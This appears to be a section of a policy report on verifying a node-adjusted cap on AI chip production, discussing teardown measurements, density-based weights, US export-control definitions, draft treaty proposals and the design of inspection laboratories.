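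A product that looks harmless can also contain restricted components. Patel and colleagues allege that a supplier packaged restricted high-bandwidth memory with a cheap 16nm logic die, and they think it used weak solder so that buyers in China could easily remove the memory. An inspector who measured only the logic die would have correctly reported 16nm but missed the reason for the shipment. An X-ray would have shown the memory stacks, but not what the buyer planned to do with them.

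A party could also make a newer node look like an older one by using loose cells on a dense process. For example, TSMC's high-performance cells on N5 have the same gate pitch as N7 and about the same density as SMIC's N+2, so neither measurement would reveal the newer process. The fin pitch probably would, since it is 28 nm on N5 and about 34 nm on TSMC's 7nm generation, a difference several times the likely measurement error. The spacing of the closest wires is less reliable because designers can space them more widely than the process requires, as Intel did in Panther Lake.

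If the whole chip used loose cells, it really would contain fewer transistors per square millimetre, and the party would gain mainly from the transistors' higher speed and lower power use. It could gain more by putting loose cells where it expected the laboratory to cut and dense cells elsewhere. By the sampling formula, if dense cells filled half the logic area, five cuts at random positions in the logic would have a 97% chance of hitting dense cells at least once, but five cuts in the same processor core might all miss them.

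## Using a teardown result to apply a node-adjusted cap

A teardown gives inspectors a few lengths and images, and often the name of a process. To apply a node-adjusted cap, they must convert these into a weight for each square millimetre of silicon. The agreement could base the weight on the node's name, on measured transistor density, or on a simple physical test such as whether the transistors are FinFETs. Each option requires the laboratory to prove something different, and the choice can change a country's allowance far more than a measurement error would.

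### Three ways to write the weight

| Basis of the weight | What the laboratory has to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Node name | The die came from one particular process | A new process has no weight until the parties agree on one |
| Measured density | The gate pitch, cell height and type of diffusion break in the densest logic on the die | The result depends on where the laboratory cuts and which constants it uses |
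| FinFET or newer transistor | The channel is not flat | A 16nm die counts as much as a 5nm die |

If weights are based on process names, the agreement needs an annex that lists each foundry's processes and their weights. The laboratory has to match the die to one entry and rule out similar ones, which is difficult for sister processes such as TSMC's N7 and N6. A process missing from the list is a bigger problem. SMIC's N+3 would have had no weight when it appeared at the end of 2025. Negotiators would have had to agree on one while SMIC was already making the chips, and both sides would have known how much silicon each proposed weight would allow under the cap.

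With a density-based weight, the laboratory doesn't need to know the process's name, and it can assign a weight to an unfamiliar process as soon as it has measured its density. But the drafters have to decide whether to use the density of the densest logic on the die or of the densest cells the process offers. An N5 die built entirely from high-performance cells has a logic density of 92.3 MTr/mm², while N5's densest cells reach 137.6. A laboratory can prove the lower figure from the die alone, but to prove the higher one it has to identify the process, which again requires a reference library. The density of the densest logic on the die is easier to verify, although using it rewards designers for choosing loose, fast cells.

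The physical test is the hardest to dispute. One fin-cut shows whether the channel is flat, and the result hardly depends on the microscope's scale. The test's wording has to cover every non-planar transistor, because Intel's 18A and other new processes have moved beyond the FinFET. But all non-planar silicon would then count equally. By TSMC's figures, N5 has 5.4 times the logic density of N16, so a country would get the most from its allowance by moving everything to its newest process. The test would work better for determining which dies fall under the cap, with density used to set how much each one counts.

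### A worked cap

Suppose an agreement limits a country to 1,000,000 mm² of AI chip silicon a year at a reference density of 137.8 MTr/mm², about that of TSMC's N5. A real cap would be much larger. Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates imply that Huawei's Ascends of 2025 contained roughly 970 million mm² of computing dies. If the weight is proportional to density, the country may produce:

allowed area = 1,000,000 mm² × 137.8 / density of the process

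For N+3, at 113.4 MTr/mm², this gives an allowance of about 1.22 million mm². The table shows how the allowance changes if the agreement classifies the same silicon differently.

| Treatment of N+3 silicon | Density used | Weight | Allowed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "5nm" | 137.8 MTr/mm² | 1.00 | 1.00 million mm² |
| Weighted by its measured density | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 0.82 | 1.22 million mm² |
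| Treated as equivalent to N6 | 107.7 MTr/mm² | 0.78 | 1.28 million mm² |
| Grouped with N+2 | 92.8 MTr/mm² | 0.67 | 1.48 million mm² |

Readers of the same teardown could defend any of these rows. Design & Reuse called N+3 "5 nm-class", while TechInsights called it a scaled extension of N+2, and a drafter might reasonably put an extension in the same class as the original. A country that got N+3 grouped with N+2 could make 48% more silicon than it could under the "5nm" label. It would then exceed the intended limit on transistors by 22%, whereas the "5nm" label would leave it 18% below.

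Measurement error matters much less than the choice of label. If the density of N+3 is off by 2% in either direction, the allowance lies between 1.19 and 1.24 million mm². That is a range of about 50,000 mm², while the allowances under the highest and lowest labels differ by 480,000 mm². But the error doesn't average out over many dies, because every N+3 die gets the same weight, so it is worth having more than one laboratory measure a process before fixing its weight for a year.

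The constants in the density formula also affect the allowance more than the measurement error does. SemiWiki's and Angstronomics' densities for TSMC's 7nm process differ by 12%, which would change the allowance for that process from 1.35 to 1.52 million mm².

Another advantage of density is that the weight changes smoothly, so a 1% increase in density reduces the allowed area by 1%. Under a system of classes, a foundry that makes its cells slightly shorter might move from "7nm" to "5nm" and lose a third of its allowance, which would give it a strong reason to dispute the boundary.

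### Equal density and unequal performance

A density-weighted cap limits the number of transistors, which is only loosely related to computing power. TSMC made both the original Ascend 910 and the 910B, but the 910B uses almost twice as much die area per processor core. Binning weakens the relationship further, because a 910B with several faulty cores switched off has the same area and density as a fully working one, and so would use as much of the allowance.

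An agreement could limit performance directly. US export rules do this with "total processing performance" (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the inputs. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition separately, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. TPP is closer to what matters for AI than the amount of silicon is, but it describes a finished chip. Inspectors can count silicon as soon as a wafer leaves the factory, before the dies are packaged or connected to memory. The two measures can differ widely for a year or more, as Huawei's stock of dies waiting for memory shows.

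### How US law defines a node

The closest legal precedent is a January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells foundries how to avoid making restricted AI chips for customers who hide what they are ordering. It defines an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" as a logic chip that is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or that has a "non-planar transistor architecture". A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip.

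BIS defines the 16/14 nanometer node by reference to a chart of node ranges in the 2016 edition of the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*. That definition depends on labels, whereas a laboratory can check for non-planar transistors on the chip itself. The physical test also covers more chips, including Intel's 22nm chips, which have FinFETs but come from a node too old to meet the 16/14 nanometer test.

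Note 1 to entry 3A090.a of the US control list gives a company three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised chip designer attests that the chip's performance is below the control limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the package is below a transistor threshold.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation about the transistor threshold.

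The threshold is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later, but there is no separate figure for 2028. BIS's explanation makes clear that the presumption is meant to apply to packages above 30 billion transistors, although one paragraph of the note, read literally, applies it to those below.

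Instead of counting transistors, the foundry can use an "approximated transistor count", which is the area of a die times the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up these counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package. This is the same sum as in a node-adjusted cap, with density as the weight, except that BIS applies it to a single package instead of a year's production.

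At N+3's density, a package reaches the threshold of 30 billion transistors with about 265 mm² of logic. The Kirin 9030 phone chip, at about 140 mm², comes to 16 billion, well below the threshold. One computing die from an Ascend 910B comes to about 60 billion at the density of TSMC's N7. A similar threshold could keep phone chips out of an AI chip cap, though it might tempt a manufacturer to split a large AI processor into several small packages.

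BIS acknowledges that this method can greatly overstate the true number. Nvidia's H100, for instance, has 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² die. The densest logic on its process has roughly 137.6 MTr/mm², so the method would give 112 billion, about 40% too high. In close cases, the foundry may estimate the count from the design file instead. The note contains no table of densities or formula for calculating them, so two foundries could get different counts for similar dies. That is acceptable in a screening rule, where it only matters whether the count crosses the threshold, but under a cap every percentage point would change the allowance.

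BIS says it chose the node as a test because customers can misstate a chip's performance, while the node is "immediately verifiable by the foundry". The US rule relies on the foundry to check its customers, but a cap could not do so because inspectors may suspect the foundry itself.

The same document shows how converting names into dimensions can go wrong. In 2022, BIS had defined advanced memory chips as those with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. In December 2024, it replaced that generation name with figures from the industry roadmap, including a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 µm². The roadmap turned out to describe a theoretical model, and real 18 nm chips had larger cells. Six weeks later, BIS raised the limit to 0.0026 µm², an increase of 37%. An agreement on AI chips could avoid this mistake by taking its reference densities from chips that laboratories have measured.

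The foundry rule has been amended but is still in force. A February 2025 BIS correction reprinted the note with the same thresholds, and Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) confirms that the rule remained in effect in mid-2026. Designers from Taiwan and certain other countries can count as authorised without prior approval if they supply information for the foundry to report. Stricter terms were due to start on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will have to apply for approval and will keep authorised status for only 180 days.

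BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made a larger change, leaving fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. The change took effect on 19 November, and the remaining routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the route through approved packaging companies has shrunk sharply, and that the aim is to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. BIS's summary of the amendment mentions no change to the node test or the 30-billion threshold.

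A second US definition comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Its regulations, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, define a legacy logic chip as one "of the 28-nanometer generation or older", and explain in brackets that this means a gate length of 28 nm or more for a planar transistor. A chip is never legacy if it has FinFETs or later transistors, uses advanced three-dimensional packaging, or is critical to national security. The explanation in brackets equates the node's name with a gate length, although the two had stopped matching by the 1990s. A laboratory that measured a 26 nm gate in a planar chip sold as 28nm could not tell from the text whether the name or the length should decide, but a chip with FinFETs is excluded whatever its node name or gate length.

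### What proposals for AI agreements count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on processes at least as advanced as 28nm. An ordinary planar 28nm chip is a legacy chip under the CHIPS Act, so the same die could be "advanced" under the treaty and "legacy" under the Act.

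The draft uses the node only as a threshold. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on how many operations a chip can do per second, and bans any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for measuring capacity this way, and both also apply to a production cap. Operations per second matter more for AI than other properties of a chip, and there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. An agreement that limited "AI chip silicon" would have to draw that line, perhaps by transistor count or the presence of high-bandwidth memory.

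To find existing chips, the draft combines supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request. It would track new chips from production onward so that none could leave the monitored system. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips in use. The draft also calls for export controls on chipmaking equipment and materials. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* also relies on monitoring the chip supply chain, to stop anyone from collecting untracked chips, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* looks for hidden computing from its electricity use.

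None of these proposals weights silicon by process node, and no other published proposal for an AI agreement appears to. One reason may be that the proposals aim to control what chips do, which requires knowing where the chips are and how fast they run. A node weight is useful only if the parties want to limit how much a country manufactures.

### From declaration to dispute

An inspection system could start with information from foundries. Each country would declare its factories, the processes they run, the gate pitch and cell height of each process, and the area of every AI die design. It would report quarterly how many dies of each design its factories had made. The US foundry rule already requires quarterly reports on certain customers, with product names and quantities, due within a month of the quarter's end.

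For each declared process, inspectors would choose wafers at the factory and collect reference chips from them. They would send some dies to laboratories and store the rest under seals from both sides. Laboratories could then compare later samples with chips the country had acknowledged as typical of the process, which would make it harder to dismiss a mismatch as a laboratory error.

Until the measurements are complete, the process needs a high provisional weight, with any excess allowance returned later, so that the country has no incentive to delay. If the provisional weight were the declared one, a country could declare a low density and then gain by obstructing the inspectors. Suppose the country in the worked example makes 250,000 mm² of N+3 dies in the first quarter at a provisional weight of 1. Once the laboratories establish a weight of 0.82, it gets back about 44,000 mm² of its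 allowance. If the country could plausibly have a process denser than the reference, the provisional weight would have to be above 1.

Random samples from warehouses and data centres would then show whether the chips in circulation match the reference chips. This could take a few dozen to several hundred samples a year, depending on how small a violation the parties want to detect. Most samples could go through a quick screen instead of a full measurement.

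A second laboratory would measure dies from the same wafers without knowing the first laboratory's results. If each density has a standard error of about 2.2%, two honest results should normally differ by less than about 6%, and the parties could average them. This tolerance is too wide to distinguish N+3 from N6, but the two would count almost equally under a density-based weight.

A larger disagreement would more likely come from where the laboratories cut than from their microscopes. They should therefore compare images first, to check that both measured logic cells with the same number of fins, and then cut new slices from the sealed dies. A third laboratory could settle any remaining disagreement. Disputes should not go first to a political body, and routine sampling and repeat measurements should not require a vote. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, initially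 made up of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections and takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block one on its own territory.

Teardowns could be fast enough for quarterly accounts. A laboratory needs only 19 to 40 hours to measure a die, so two laboratories working in parallel could finish within the month after a quarter ends if the samples arrive promptly. In most quarters they would only be confirming an existing weight, because new processes are rare. SMIC's three 7nm-class processes, for example, reached the market roughly two years apart. If a dispute lasted longer than a quarter, the accounts would continue with the provisional weight, and the parties could correct the balance afterwards.

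### Who would run the laboratories

Commercial laboratories have the most experience and the largest libraries, but TechInsights and SemiAnalysis sell their findings to chipmakers and investors, and a surprising result about SMIC attracts more attention than one that confirms expectations. China has also made it illegal to send data to TechInsights, so China would have to lift that ban or insist on a different laboratory.

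The United States already requires independent testing for some AI chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters that want a case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 going to China must first have a third-party laboratory test every shipment. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, and it must not have a financial interest in any party to the sale. It checks performance figures such as TPP and memory bandwidth, but the rule doesn't require it to establish the process node.

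BIS also requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States, to do the testing there, and not to be controlled by companies from China or other embargoed countries. These conditions protect against commercial bias but introduce national bias. China would be very unlikely to accept them in a treaty, as would the United States if a laboratory in Shanghai were the only one allowed to test SMIC's chips.

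Nuclear inspections suggest a way around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own laboratories in Austria and also sends samples to approved laboratories in its member states. For chips, each side could nominate a laboratory, and the inspectorate could run a third. The inspectorate would remove the chips' markings and mix in control chips made on known processes. Bias would show up if one laboratory repeatedly found SMIC's chips denser than the others did, or misreported the control chips. Blind testing works less well for well-known designs, because an analyst may recognise an Ascend die from its layout. For those, the inspectorate could send small pieces of logic instead of whole dies.

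Chipmakers would probably object most strongly to the loss of trade secrets, because a teardown can reveal the shapes, materials and spacing of the transistors. This objection is fairly weak for chips already on sale, since anyone who subscribes to TechInsights can already buy a reconstruction of how SMIC makes N+3. It is stronger for chips that never reach the market, such as those for military use. A density-based weight limits what must be disclosed, because the laboratory has to report only the gate pitch, cell height, number of fins and type of diffusion break, and needs no design file or list of materials. A weight based on node names would require more disclosure, because the laboratory may need materials and fin shapes to distinguish two similar processes. Each side would still have to trust the other's laboratory not to keep extra images, or have the chips cut in a shared facility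 where both could watch.

### Inspecting the factory instead

Inspectors could avoid much of this work by counting wafers at the factory. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm², so the 1.22 million mm² in the worked example is only about 17 wafers. Even a cap a thousand times larger would be around 17,000 wafers a year, which inspectors with cameras and seals could count one by one. They would know which factory made each wafer and when, neither of which a teardown can reliably establish. They could also see whether the factory had an EUV machine.

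Inspectors can't determine the pitches on a wafer by watching it pass through the factory. The factory has its own electron microscopes, and its records show which process each wafer went through, but the owner controls both. Inspectors would still need to take some dies away and measure them independently. They would also have to find out which wafers carried AI chips, since a foundry can make phone and AI processors on the same line. The total wafer area is larger than the area of working chips, because some dies are incomplete at the edge and others are defective, so the agreement would have to specify which of these count.

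Factory inspections are also far more intrusive than teardowns. Inspectors who spend months beside a production line can learn its output, defect rate, equipment suppliers and customers, none of which a teardown reveals directly. A foundry might consider this information more valuable than the spacing of its gates. SMIC would have particular reason to worry, because the United States could use a list of its suppliers to tighten export controls.

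Inspectors at declared factories would also miss chips made at a secret plant, but a chip bought on the open market might show a process or die that appears in no declaration. Factory monitoring can therefore measure the total silicon area, while teardown supplies the node weight and checks for chips from undeclared plants. If a country kept inspectors out of its factories, laboratories could still work out the weight of each chip they obtained. The total area would then depend on the country's own figures or on outside estimates, which for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascend chips.
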